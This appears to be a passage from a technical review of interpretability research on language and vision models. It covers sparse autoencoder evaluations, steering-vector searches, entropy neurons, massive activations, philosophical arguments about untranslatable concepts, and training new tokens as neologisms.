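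Rao and colleagues found a shortcut for naming latents learned from CLIP, an OpenAI model that places images and text in a shared space. They named each latent after whichever of 20,000 common English words lay closest to its decoder direction. The method can only give names that are in this vocabulary. Two latents received the name "bridges", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. Each got the more exact name once the researchers added it to the list. When they removed "bridge", the names became "prague" and "lisbon". People rated the latents as more consistent than CLIP's neurons, but often saw no theme in latents that were far from any word.

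A classifier built on the CLIP latents was almost as accurate as a linear probe on CLIP's full output (72.9% against 73.3% on ImageNet, a standard image collection). The names also let Rao and colleagues correct a classifier they had trained on pictures in which land birds always appeared on land and water birds on water. When they kept only the bird-related concepts, its accuracy on land birds over water rose from 71.3% to 86.6%.

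### Are dictionary features easier to interpret than neurons?

If superposition is the reason neurons are hard to name, directions from a learned dictionary should be easier for people to understand. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues tested this in *Local vs Distributed Representations* (2024), using 80 neurons from ResNet50, an image classifier. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most and used non-negative matrix factorisation to split the layer's activations on those images into ten directions. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest. Like an SAE, non-negative matrix factorisation rebuilds activations from a dictionary.

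Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or direction and nine that barely activated it. They then chose which of two further images belonged with the strong group, so guessing would be right half the time. The researchers recruited 560 people for three experiments and analysed the 393 who passed the practice and attention checks.

| Experiment | Dictionary directions | Neurons |
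|---|---|---|
| Original images | 83.5% | 78.8% |
| Weak images matched by subject where possible | 85.1% | 76.2% |
| Synthetic images added | 80.0% | 74.1% |

The second experiment addressed a way to pass the test without knowing what the strong images share. If all the weak images show monkeys, for example, a participant can simply reject a monkey. Dictionary directions kept their advantage after matching, though the larger gap could be due to chance. The advantage also grew in deeper layers. Setting a direction to zero lowered the network's score for its prediction more than setting a neuron to zero did, except in the first block of layers.

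Dictionaries therefore help, but only by five to nine points over neurons, with which people already did fairly well. Colin and colleagues call their measure a "loose proxy" for interpretability, since someone can sort images correctly without being able to explain what the images have in common.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

A more demanding test is whether SAEs help with a task that can also be done without them. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) applied this test to probing. They assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline made the front page, and trained probes on activations from Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model. The SAE probes used only the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. The ordinary probes used the activations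 directly, with five methods ranging from logistic regression to small neural networks.

For each of the 113 tasks, the researchers chose the method that did best on separate validation data and then measured its performance on the test data. Choosing among the many SAE probes by their test results would have overstated how well they perform. The researchers ran this procedure first without SAE probes among the candidates and then with them. Adding the SAE probes led them to choose one on 14 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly.

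The researchers expected SAEs to do better under harder conditions, where starting from meaningful units might make up for poor data. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, and flipped up to half the labels. SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement in any of these settings, and often generalised worse when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts. One latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99 where guessing gives 0.5. On French translations it scored 0.64, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

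Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset, but Kantamneni and colleagues failed to replicate it. Their SAE probes beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets when using only the last token, and on 19.6% when using every token, as Anthropic's had. The latter figure fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes also had a good way of using every token, so comparison with weak ordinary probes may explain part of Anthropic's result.

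In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested both detection and steering, using 500 concepts at each of two layers in two Gemma models. They took the concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for these models. A language model wrote 144 training examples for each concept, and harder examples for the detection test. For steering, a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, on whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any one of them is low.

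| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

LoRA retrains a model by adjusting a small number of added weights. The last two rows separate the quality of the latents from the quality of their labels. Detection was poor when Wu and colleagues used the latent whose label matched the concept. When they instead used the labelled examples to pick the best latent, the score rose to 0.917, so most of the shortfall came from the choice of latent. Even then, the SAE scored only about as well as counting words, and choosing a better detector did not improve steering. Wu and colleagues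 say that poor labels at least partly explain the SAEs' poor performance, since the automatic labels tend to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract features.

### Concepts as inputs and as outputs

These results damaged the reputation of SAEs. According to Peng and colleagues, Google DeepMind's interpretability team responded by giving SAE research a lower priority. Peng and colleagues argue that both comparisons tested SAEs on the wrong tasks. Detection and steering start with a concept somebody has already specified, such as "basketball player" or "Golden Gate Bridge", whereas discovery means finding out which of countless possible concepts predicts an outcome or is active while a model does a task.

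Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) will probably do worse than probes at detecting a concept chosen in advance, and worse than prompting at steering a model toward it. An SAE's latents come from the activation, so they can't contain more information than it does and usually contain less. This gives a probe on the activation itself an advantage. Prompting steers well because developers train chat models to follow instructions. An SAE adds a long list of concepts to search.

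Mistakes also matter less in discovery than in detection. A "protest" latent that misses half of all texts about protests is a poor detector, but it may still lead a researcher to suspect that headlines about protests attract more readers. The researcher can then test this by labeling the headlines directly, without using the SAE again.

Their main example is a method by Movva and others (2025) for generating hypotheses from text, such as what makes people click on a headline. The method has three steps:

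1. Train an SAE on embeddings of the texts, which turns each text into a short list of active latents.
2. Use a statistical model to select the latents that best predict the outcome. One option is LASSO, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero.
3. Have a language model describe each selected latent from texts that do and don't activate it.

The description becomes a hypothesis, such as "headlines that mention protests receive more engagement". Movva and others found that their method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, counts of short phrases, prompting a language model for ideas, or selecting entries of the embeddings without an SAE. Raters also found its hypotheses more helpful. This is direct evidence for the claim about discovery, though it comes from the method's developers, several of whom also wrote the reply. A hypothesis can be significant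 only because of some other factor, for instance if protest stories mostly run in a popular section. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) accounts for such factors in the second step.

Discovery can also mean finding out how a model does something. Lindsey and others (2025) had a model complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Using a sparse method slightly different from a standard SAE, they found a "rabbit" feature that was active before the model had written any of the second line. This suggested that the model plans its rhymes, and further interventions confirmed it. A researcher could have trained a probe for "rabbit" at that point, but only after guessing that it was worth looking for there.

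Kantamneni and colleagues supply the best evidence against a sharp divide, because they also used latents to look for problems nobody had specified. One latent responded to ungrammatical sentences, and its activations conflicted with many labels in CoLA, a well-known dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. A majority vote of three language models differed from about 25% of the labels. Another latent seemed to separate human writing from ChatGPT's but responded mainly to punctuation, because the ChatGPT samples more often ended in a full stop. The researchers made both discoveries with SAEs, then found that they could also have made them with logistic regression by looking at the texts it scored highest. They grant that a single classifier picks out one broad pattern, whereas latents can separate several. SAEs may therefore help most when there are many patterns to find, or when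 nobody has thought to train the relevant classifier.

### Later results on steering

SAEs have since done better on known concepts as well. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features*, distinguish what activates a latent from how the latent affects the model's output. They project a latent's direction straight onto the model's vocabulary to find the tokens it favours. An input score measures how well those tokens match the text that activates the latent, and an output score measures how well they match the latent's effect on generated text. Latents with high output scores steered much better, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective even when they looked relevant. This may help explain why choosing a better detector did not improve steering in AxBench.

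In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used that output score in a new way of labelling latents. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with words such as "baseball", and looked for latents that were active on posts with a given tag but not on others. They discarded latents with low output scores, kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs, and tuned the steering strength for each pair. On AxBench's measure, steering with these latents performed nearly as well as LoRA but worse than prompting.

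This narrows the gap, but keeping the best 50 pairs shows only that some latents steer well. AxBench tested 500 particular concepts, and an SAE may have no good latent for a given concept. The tags are also human labels, so the method again takes the concept as an input.

A concept may also be spread over several latents. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that choosing the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour is not the best way to steer it. Latents with directions similar to that of a probe for the behaviour had comparable effects, which suggests also including those that the correlation ranking leaves out.

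### Are the latents the network's own units?

A latent can be useful for generating hypotheses without being a unit that the network itself uses. Accurate reconstruction is not enough to show that SAEs uncover the network's own features. In the French example, a different dictionary with the four directions (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), which run along the two neurons, also rebuilds all eight texts exactly, with at most two latents active on each. But two of its latents are active on the news reports and the other two on recipes, so a person reading the top examples would never find the language features. This dictionary would even have a lower L1 penalty. With directions of unit length, its latent values add up to 28 over the eight texts, compared with about 31 for the dictionary of languages and topics.

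Real SAEs show a similar ambiguity. Training begins from random weights, and Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that SAEs differing only in their random seed learn different features from the same data. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, cite this result and note that if two runs produce different dictionaries, the "same" change to a concept will alter the network's activations in different ways. They argue that methods should come with a proof of when their results are unique, apart from trivial differences such as the order of the latents.

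The features an SAE finds also depend on the size of its dictionary. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) describes experiments in which Leask and others (2025) inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one trained on the same model. About a third of the larger SAE's latents captured something the smaller one lacked. In another experiment, latents from the larger SAE were combinations of simpler ones. Lin and Liu treat the two findings as evidence against two common assumptions, that an SAE recovers the network's true set of features and that each feature has no smaller parts. They say papers that rely on these assumptions rarely state them.

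Some of these findings are stronger evidence against SAEs than others. A larger dictionary should contain latents that a smaller one had no room for, so missing latents alone are not surprising. Differences between seeds are harder to dismiss, because the data and the dictionary size stay the same.

### A test for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) proposed in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that a fixed set of basic features could exist even though different SAEs find different features. They assume that a text's representation is exactly *f(x) = Az(x)*, where the columns of *A* are *M* feature directions and at most *K* entries of *z(x)* are active for any text. They also require that no combination of up to 2*K* directions comes close to cancelling out. The two-neuron example breaks this rule because its French and English directions cancel exactly, so it allows more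 than one dictionary.

They prove that, under these assumptions and if the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations, the dictionary is unique in a strong sense. Any other dictionary that describes every text exactly must use at least *K* directions on some texts. If it has fewer than *M* directions in total, it must use at least 2*K* on some texts. They call the features in the unique dictionary atomic.

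No SAE is likely to be large enough to hold all the atomic features, so a second theorem deals with dictionaries that are too small. Rank the features from most to least common, and let $p_i$ be the share of texts in which feature *i* is active. A well-trained dictionary of size *m* recovers feature *i* if

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j > m} p_j,$$

where *C* is a constant. A feature has to be common compared with everything that doesn't fit in the dictionary. As the dictionary grows the sum shrinks, and rarer features qualify.

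Peng, Kleinberg and Garg tested the theory's three predictions on two embedding models, one from Google and one from Nvidia. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents and counted two directions as the same if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7.

Many features in a small SAE should reappear in every larger one. In SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of directions for the Google model and 69.4% for the Nvidia model had matches in all five larger sizes.

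SAEs trained on different data should share the features that are common in both. Between 26% and 59% of their directions matched across pairs of training sets. For principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, the figure was at most 15% and usually close to zero.

The third prediction is that broad features, which are commonly observed to "split" into narrower ones as SAEs grow, should eventually return alongside the narrow ones. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg followed a latent for the initial letter "a". In an SAE with 512 latents, it responded to 96% of the examples beginning with "ab". With 2,048 latents, it responded to only 24%, because a separate "ab" latent had taken over. With 131,072, a general "a" latent responded to 95%, and the "ab" latent was also present.

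They explain the dip by comparing latents to molecules that combine several atoms. The French example can show the same effect. If only one latent may be active per text, the four directions for languages and topics reconstruct the texts badly, with an average squared error of 2.25. Using four latents for French recipes, French news, English recipes and English news instead reduces the error to 0.14. "French" then has no latent of its own, although the network represents it as before. The "a" latent's dip disappeared when the researchers let the smaller SAEs use as many active latents as the largest. Some apparent instability may therefore come from a poor choice of sparsity.

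The results give some support to the idea that SAEs find something real, but the theory is only that "many" features should match, with no number that would count as failure. About 30% of the directions in the 4,096-latent SAEs did not persist, and at least 41% did not match across training sets. The largest SAEs for the two embedding models had about 11,000 matching latents out of 131,072, judged by whether they responded to the same texts. The tests do not cover the case Paulo and Belrose raised, in which only the seed changes, and they use embeddings rather than the activations inside a model that writes text. None of them changes a network's activations, so they do not show whether a direction that appears in every dictionary affects what the network does.

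## Studying features by what they do, without a name

Suppose that a latent appears in every SAE that researchers train on a model, but nobody can say what the texts that activate it have in common. Researchers can still record when it is active, change its value and measure the effect on the model's output. Pierucci and colleagues build a research programme on this possibility. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, recommends a definition that suits this programme. It recommends defining a feature as an independent component of the model, whether or not it matches a human concept, because more capable models may learn features that people find harder to recognise.

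### Designation and interpretation

Pierucci and colleagues distinguish designating a structure from interpreting it. Designating a structure means specifying which one is under study, and an index number, a set of coordinates or a procedure for isolating it is enough. Interpreting it means saying, in human concepts, what distinction it encodes. In the French example, "the direction (1, −1)" designates a feature and "French" interprets it.

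Not every pattern in the activations counts as a representation. On their definition, a structure represents a distinction only if its variation tracks some regularity across a range of contexts and it takes part in the model's computation in a reproducible way. They then set three conditions for a candidate xeno-representation, their term for one that people have no adequate concept for:

1. Researchers can identify it again across a defined set of contexts.
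2. Changing it affects the model's computation or behaviour.
3. The available methods of description give a weak or unstable account of it, although the structure itself stays stable.

The first two are ordinary experimental requirements. The third depends on how good the methods of description are, so a latent could meet it simply because the language model writes poor labels.

### A protocol without labels

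The search starts with structure that recurs, such as a direction or subspace that several methods find in different datasets. The next step is to intervene. If *Z* is the candidate's value and *Y* is some measurable outcome, steering tests whether

$$P(Y \mid do(Z = z + \delta)) \neq P(Y \mid do(Z = z)),$$

where *do* means that the researcher sets the value, as opposed to waiting for inputs on which it happens to occur. Ablation replaces *z* + δ with a reference value $z_{\text{ref}}$. Pierucci and colleagues warn that zero is not always the right reference, because zero need not mean that the feature is absent.

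The outcome needs a definition but not a familiar meaning. One example is the probability that the first and fifteenth words of a text both contain the letter "a". In the French example, a researcher who knew no French could record the effect of steering as a rise in the probability of certain token numbers.

Any large enough push will change a model's output, so the third step is to compare the candidate with random directions of the same length. In an activation with 4,096 entries, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.016 with the candidate. If random pushes change the outcome as much as the candidate does, the candidate's effect is probably general disruption. Pierucci and colleagues also recommend checking whether the text has merely become less fluent.

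With no name to supply a prediction, an exploratory run has to do so, and new data have to test it. The separation matters because a search can cover a great many combinations. With 1,000 latents and 20 outcomes there are 20,000 comparisons, and about 1,000 of them would pass a 5% significance test by chance. Pierucci and colleagues therefore want researchers to fix the candidate, the outcome and the procedure before the final test. They suggest summarising the result with a Bayes factor,

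$$BF_{10} = \frac{P(D \mid H_1)}{P(D \mid H_0)},$$

which compares how well two models predict the data *D*. The first, $H_0$, allows only for differences between contexts and general disruption, while $H_1$ adds an effect specific to the candidate.

The last step is to map the structure's geometry. Researchers can measure how many dimensions it occupies, which other features lie near it, and whether it persists from layer to layer. They can also look for an operation *T* that combines two representations into a third, $T(\xi_1, \xi_2) \approx \xi_3$, and check that it works on contexts they didn't use to choose it.

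A candidate that passes all these tests matters to the model's computation, but it may still turn out to have an ordinary description, as Pierucci and colleagues accept.

### The cardinality argument

Pierucci and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect that human descriptions cover only some of the possible properties. Let $\mathcal{Z}$ be the set of states a layer can be in. A property divides the states into those that have it and those that don't, so each property corresponds to a subset of $\mathcal{Z}$. A description is a finite string of symbols, whether in English, mathematics or computer code. All finite strings can be put in a numbered list, but the subsets of an infinite $\mathcal{Z}$ cannot, so if $\mathcal{Z}$ is infinite, some properties have no description.

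Cantor's diagonal argument shows that some properties have no finite description. We can list all finite descriptions in order and pair each with a different state. We can then define a new property that includes each paired state exactly when the property described by its partner leaves it out. The new property differs from every property on the list, so it has no finite description. In fact, almost all properties have none.

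The mathematics is sound, but it isn't specific to neural networks. It applies equally to a thermometer whose reading can be any real number, so it doesn't show that networks contain alien concepts. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that most possible properties are irrelevant to the model, and that whether trained networks use any indescribable ones is an empirical question.

Any property that a real network computes has a finite description, because the network's weights and code are a finite string and Pierucci and colleagues count code as description. For example, "the states in which this direction exceeds 3" has a finite description, however complicated the direction's role.

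Their argument for finite networks concerns how long a description must be, rather than whether one exists. Real activations have limited precision, so a layer has a finite number of states, *N*, and $2^N$ possible properties. Descriptions of up to *n* bits can pick out fewer than $2^{n+1}$ properties, so most properties need close to *N* bits. A layer with 4,096 entries of 16 bits each has up to $2^{65{,}536}$ states, and describing a typical property would take about that many bits.

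But a model with 8 billion 16-bit weights takes up only 128 billion bits, so it can't compute most of those properties either. A network could well use features whose shortest adequate description is longer than a readable sentence but shorter than 128 billion bits, and only experiments can show whether it does.

### Addition on a circle

The best-understood case of researchers finding structure before they could say what it meant comes from a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer language-model-style network to add numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The inputs were arbitrary tokens, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4. The "grokking" in the title is when such a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns to handle new ones.

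One of the researchers, Tom Lieberum, noticed that the network's internal values rose and fell at regular intervals as the input numbers increased. A Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves of different frequencies, showed that the embeddings made significant use of only six frequencies. Later parts of the network relied on five of them, numbers 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

For each frequency *k*, the network places the input *a* on a circle at the angle $\theta_a = w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and treats *b* in the same way. It then adds the two angles with a standard identity,

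$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a \cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a \sin\theta_b,$$

and gives each possible answer *c* a score that is approximately a weighted sum of $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ over the five frequencies. For 100 + 20, every cosine equals 1 at the right answer, 7. With a single frequency the closest wrong answers would score about 0.998, which is almost a tie. The five waves favour different wrong answers, so adding them makes the right one stand out.

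Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by ablation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores made the network's error much larger, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%. They also found ten directions in the network's hidden layer, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten halved the error. Removing them raised it to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 it would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

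This feature had no everyday name, and a list of the inputs that most activate a neuron would have been puzzling. But human concepts can capture it, because trigonometry describes it exactly. The particular frequencies have no deeper meaning. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) finds that frequencies compete within each neuron and that the winner depends on the network's random starting values.

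### Neurons that regulate confidence

Some neurons in the last layer of the language model GPT-2 attracted attention because they had unusually large output weights but seemed to have hardly any effect on which token came next. Training penalises large weights, so the neurons were probably doing something useful. Katz and Belinkov speculated that they added a constant to the activation. Gurnee and others later found that increasing the neurons' activity changed the entropy of the output, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over tokens, and called them entropy neurons.

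Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out how entropy neurons do this. A matrix at the end of the model converts the activation into a score for every token. In GPT-2 Small, about a dozen of the activation's 768 dimensions have almost no effect on these scores, and entropy neurons write almost entirely to those dimensions. Their output makes the activation longer without directly changing any score. Layer normalisation then rescales the activation to a standard size, which shrinks its components in the other dimensions.

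Suppose two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, which give them probabilities of 88% and 12%. If an entropy neuron halves the scores, the probabilities become 73% and 27%. The first token is still more likely, but the model is less confident.

To test this, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its average value, once with the rescaling allowed to change and once with it held constant. Holding the rescaling constant made no significant difference to the effect of fixing 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed a large part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. The researchers found similar neurons in several other model families, including LLaMA 2 and Gemma.

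Like the circles, these neurons fit a familiar human concept, in this case "confidence." They were hard to name because their role lies in what they do to the output. A researcher who looked only for a theme in the texts that activate them could easily have missed it. The standard method of reading a neuron's effect directly from the scores it promotes could easily have missed it too, because that method ignores the rescaling.

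### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, started by looking only at the size of the numbers in a layer's output. (In their title, "activation" means one of these numbers, not the whole list.) In LLaMA2-7B, they found that at most four of about 40,000 numbers were enormous, with the largest above 2,600 and the median around 0.2. The large numbers always appeared in entries 1415 and 2533, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break.

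| Change to LLaMA2-7B | Average accuracy on five tests |
|---|---|
| None | 68.95% |
| Set the massive activations to zero | 36.75% |
| Set them to their average values | 68.94% |

Setting the same number of typical-sized entries to zero did no harm. The model therefore depends heavily on the massive activations, but only as near-constants. Pierucci and colleagues are right to worry about the reference value, because someone who tried only zero here might have concluded that the massive activations carried vital information about the text.

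Later layers direct most of their attention to the tokens that carry the large numbers, or massive activations. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this in a smaller model, LLaMA-3.2-1B, to a single number, entry 894 of the first token's activation. When the researchers set it to −2.5 or above, the first token received about 89% of the next layer's attention. At −7.5 or below, the massive activations vanished and the first token's share fell to about 46%.

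Researchers could thus locate these structures, control them and measure their effects while knowing them only by number. Sun and colleagues say they act as fixed biases. A component can be essential to a network without being a concept of any kind, human or otherwise. It isn't clear that these structures represent anything under Pierucci and colleagues' definition, because their values hardly vary with the text and, apart from marking a few positions, they track no regularity in it.

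### Searching for steering vectors without labels

Researchers can also search directly for directions with large effects. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, a 2024 project, adds a vector of fixed length at an early layer and adjusts its direction to change a later layer's activations as much as possible. The procedure does not specify a behaviour to look for. Different starting points can lead to different vectors, and the researcher can require each new vector to be perpendicular to the earlier ones.

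At a suitable length, some of these vectors changed the content of the model's answers while keeping them fluent. Random vectors of the same length usually only rephrased the answers or left them unchanged. In one experiment, a vector found using a single arithmetic question raised a small model's accuracy on other questions of the same type from 11% to 63%. The outputs showed the model reasoning step by step, so the vector was then named a "chain-of-thought vector".

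Later, *Deep causal transcoding* trained a small network to imitate how changes pass through ten or more layers of a model, then took steering vectors from the small network's weights. *Gradient Atoms* (2026) looked for recurring patterns in how individual training examples would change the model's weights.

*Unsupervised Discovery of Steering Vectors* gives an idea of how often such searches find something nameable. It retrained a model 20 times to answer differently from the original, then tried to reproduce each change with a single vector. This worked well in five cases. Three of the vectors had clear effects: asking follow-up questions, preaching and showing empathy. A language model labelled another "adds a third character to the conversation", but subtracting that vector reliably produced alliterative, poetic text. Pierucci and colleagues have this kind of unstable description in mind,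 though the most likely explanation is that the vector mixes two familiar things. One of the 20 retrained models became rude almost everywhere, but the researcher found no single vector that reproduced this easily named behaviour.

In robotics, a measured effect can replace a name. *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies by Steering Them* (2026) learns directions without motion labels, then measures how far each one moves the predicted endpoint of the robot's arm on new observations. The controller uses the resulting three numbers per direction to combine directions and reach a chosen target. People can still understand these effects, since they are movements through space.

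These searches also reveal a problem with identifying a feature by its effect. *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* describes more than 800 mutually perpendicular vectors that each made a model answer in code. The model's activations have 2,048 entries. The vectors were much longer than the original one, and when the researcher shortened some of them to its length, the model stopped writing code. Without that check, the vectors would have looked like 800 equally good code features.

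Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that a steering vector's effect on the output cannot single out one direction. A small steering vector $v$ changes the output scores by approximately $Jv$, where $J$ is a matrix of sensitivities. If $Jv_0 = 0$, then $v$ and $v + v_0$ have approximately the same effect. In the French example, the effects are exactly the same because the output depends only on the first neuron minus the second. Adding (2, 2) to the steering vector therefore does not change the output, and the vectors (2, −2) and (4, 0) both raise the probability of French to 73%.

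Their experiments support this less strongly than the mathematics does. Adding random perpendicular vectors of length 1 hardly changed how formal, polite or positive the steered text was. But random directions usually have little effect, and a vector of length 1 may be small compared with the one it modifies. They also found that two ways of deriving a vector gave similar scores even when the vectors pointed in very different directions, which could happen if neither vector had much effect.

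Still, the argument shows why the protocol needs its first and last steps. If many directions have the same effect, researchers need other evidence to decide which one the network uses, such as which direction varies with the inputs and how it relates to other features. Another difficulty is that steering is unreliable for many behaviours even when it works on average, as Braun (2025) reports in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*.

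### Features that acquire names later

All the well-understood features in these examples now have descriptions. One objection to looking for unnameable features is that a feature without a name may get one later. High-low frequency detectors were puzzling until someone looked carefully, and grandmasters learned to use some of AlphaZero's ideas. Freiesleben points out that a network might tell sweaters from shoes by typical textures, a cue that people don't use. But once somebody has found that cue, "typical sweater texture" is a good description of it.

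The objection is strong against any claim that a feature is permanently beyond human understanding. Failed attempts to describe a feature can't establish that, because a better method or a new branch of mathematics might succeed. The examples don't prove that every feature can be understood, either. Researchers mostly publish the features they manage to explain, so published successes are weak evidence of how many attempts fail.

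Pierucci and colleagues avoid the stronger claim by limiting their third condition to the methods available now. They hope researchers will progress from designation to partial translation and eventually to understanding. The condition would be more informative if researchers reported which describers had tried, how long their descriptions could be and how well those descriptions predicted the feature. For example, someone could refute the claim that no description of under 100 words predicts a particular latent better than chance.

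### Davidson's argument

The philosopher Donald Davidson raised a more basic objection in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974). He argued that it makes no clear sense to say that different languages or scientific traditions can divide up the world in ways that nobody can translate from one to another.

In the first case, nothing in the foreign scheme can be translated. To be a real alternative way of describing the world, the scheme must be both largely true and untranslatable. But to explain what makes a foreign sentence true, an interpreter has to state its truth condition in words she understands, as in "*Schnee ist weiß*" is true if and only if snow is white. Davidson held that people cannot understand truth in a language independently of this kind of translation, so "true but untranslatable" has no clear meaning.

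If only part of a language resists translation, an interpreter can work out what speakers mean, but only by assuming that they are right about most things. Some mismatches will remain, and Davidson thought nothing could settle whether they reflect different concepts or different beliefs about the same things. Similarly, when the "sentiment neuron" responds to a text that people consider neutral, it may be tracking something other than sentiment or tracking sentiment badly.

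One reply is that features are not sentences. Latent 4,017 is neither true nor false, and researchers don't have to translate it to show that changing it alters the output. This defends the experiments, but if nobody can say what the latent is about, or when it is mistaken, it is unclear why it should count as a concept and not just a mechanism. Pierucci and colleagues call the region they want to explore "semantic", but under their definition of a representation, that word means fairly little.

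Researchers can also change a network's internal states, which gives them evidence that Davidson's interpreter lacked. Suppose the sentiment neuron responds both to angry reviews and to some neutral legal notices. If later layers handle the two in the same way, that is some evidence that the network groups them together. If later layers correct for the notices, the neuron's response looks more like an error. Such tests won't always give a clear answer, but they offer a practical way to distinguish a different concept from a mistake.

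Thomas Nagel challenged the conclusion itself in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He imagined people whose minds never develop beyond the age of nine, so there are truths they could never grasp. A philosopher among them who denied that such truths exist would be wrong. Nagel saw no reason to think that ordinary adults can grasp everything that any possible mind could. The analogy helps us understand how some concepts could be out of our reach, but it isn't evidence that any network has such a concept.

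A final reply is that people can learn a concept they cannot translate. Someone can learn a foreign word's meaning by living among people who use it, even if her own language has no equivalent. The lack of a translation would then show only that people do not have the concept yet.

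## Teaching people the machine's concepts

Hewitt and colleagues want interpretability researchers to treat a network's concepts like foreign words that people can learn but not translate. If a model groups cases in a way that people don't, researchers should coin a word for the grouping, called a neologism, and learn how to use it. Hewitt and colleagues also want to use neologisms to teach models human concepts.

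### The case for new words

A new word gives people a short way to refer to something. Without the words "fork" and "pin", chess players would need a sentence or a diagram each time. An index number such as "latent 4,017" does this too, and Hewitt and colleagues accept that being able to refer to a concept is different from understanding it. They argue that words can also do things that index numbers can't.

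Words in common use tend to have a useful level of abstraction. English has no single word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table, because such a word would hardly ever apply again. The word "thing" applies so widely that a listener learns almost nothing from it. Hewitt and colleagues see both problems in AI research. An exact account of every computation in a network is too detailed to reuse, while tests of outputs alone are too coarse to explain much about future behaviour.

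People can also combine words. Anyone who knows "house" can make sense of "houseboat" and "courthouse". Similarly, someone with a word for a model's idea of a good answer could ask for short answers that are good in that sense. Hewitt and colleagues also think an unfamiliar word makes people less likely to read human meanings into a network, so they would add a subscript to "sentiment".

Hewitt and colleagues borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that learners can, with help, acquire what is just beyond their present understanding. This limits the proposal, because a word for a concept much further away would mean nothing to the learner.

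### Training a new word

The method adds one token to a language model's vocabulary and trains only that token's embedding, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever a prompt doesn't contain the new token.

The training data pair each prompt *x* with a preferred response $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$. If $p_{\theta_0}$ is the probability the model gives a response before training and $p_\theta$ the probability during training, the loss is

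$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y_c|x)}{p_\theta(y_r|x)} - \log\frac{p_{\theta_0}(y_c|x)}{p_{\theta_0}(y_r|x)}\right]\right) - \log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_c|x)}{p_{\theta_0}(y_c|x)}\right),$$

with β = 0.2. The first term falls when the preferred response gains on the rejected one. On its own, it can fall even if both become less likely, as long as the rejected response loses more. This happened in early experiments, and the model's text degenerated. The second term discourages it by rewarding an increase in the preferred response's own probability. If training halves the probability of the preferred response and quarters that of the rejected one, the first term falls from 0.693 to 0.626, but the second rises from 0.693 to 0.765, so the model gains nothing.

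Hewitt and colleagues tried the method on the small model Gemma 2B. To create a word about length, they took instructions such as "Ensure that the response is between 600-1000 words" and replaced "Ensure" with the new token. The preferred responses had the right length. On new instructions, Gemma's responses never met either of the two length limits tested without the new word, but many more did with it.

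For a new word about diversity, the preferred response was one that a stronger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had written to differ from its earlier responses. The researchers then asked Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing has a 69% chance of finding the number within 10 guesses, and over 99% within 40. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so it had only about a 20% chance even with 100 guesses. The new word made its guesses more varied and substantially raised its chance of success.

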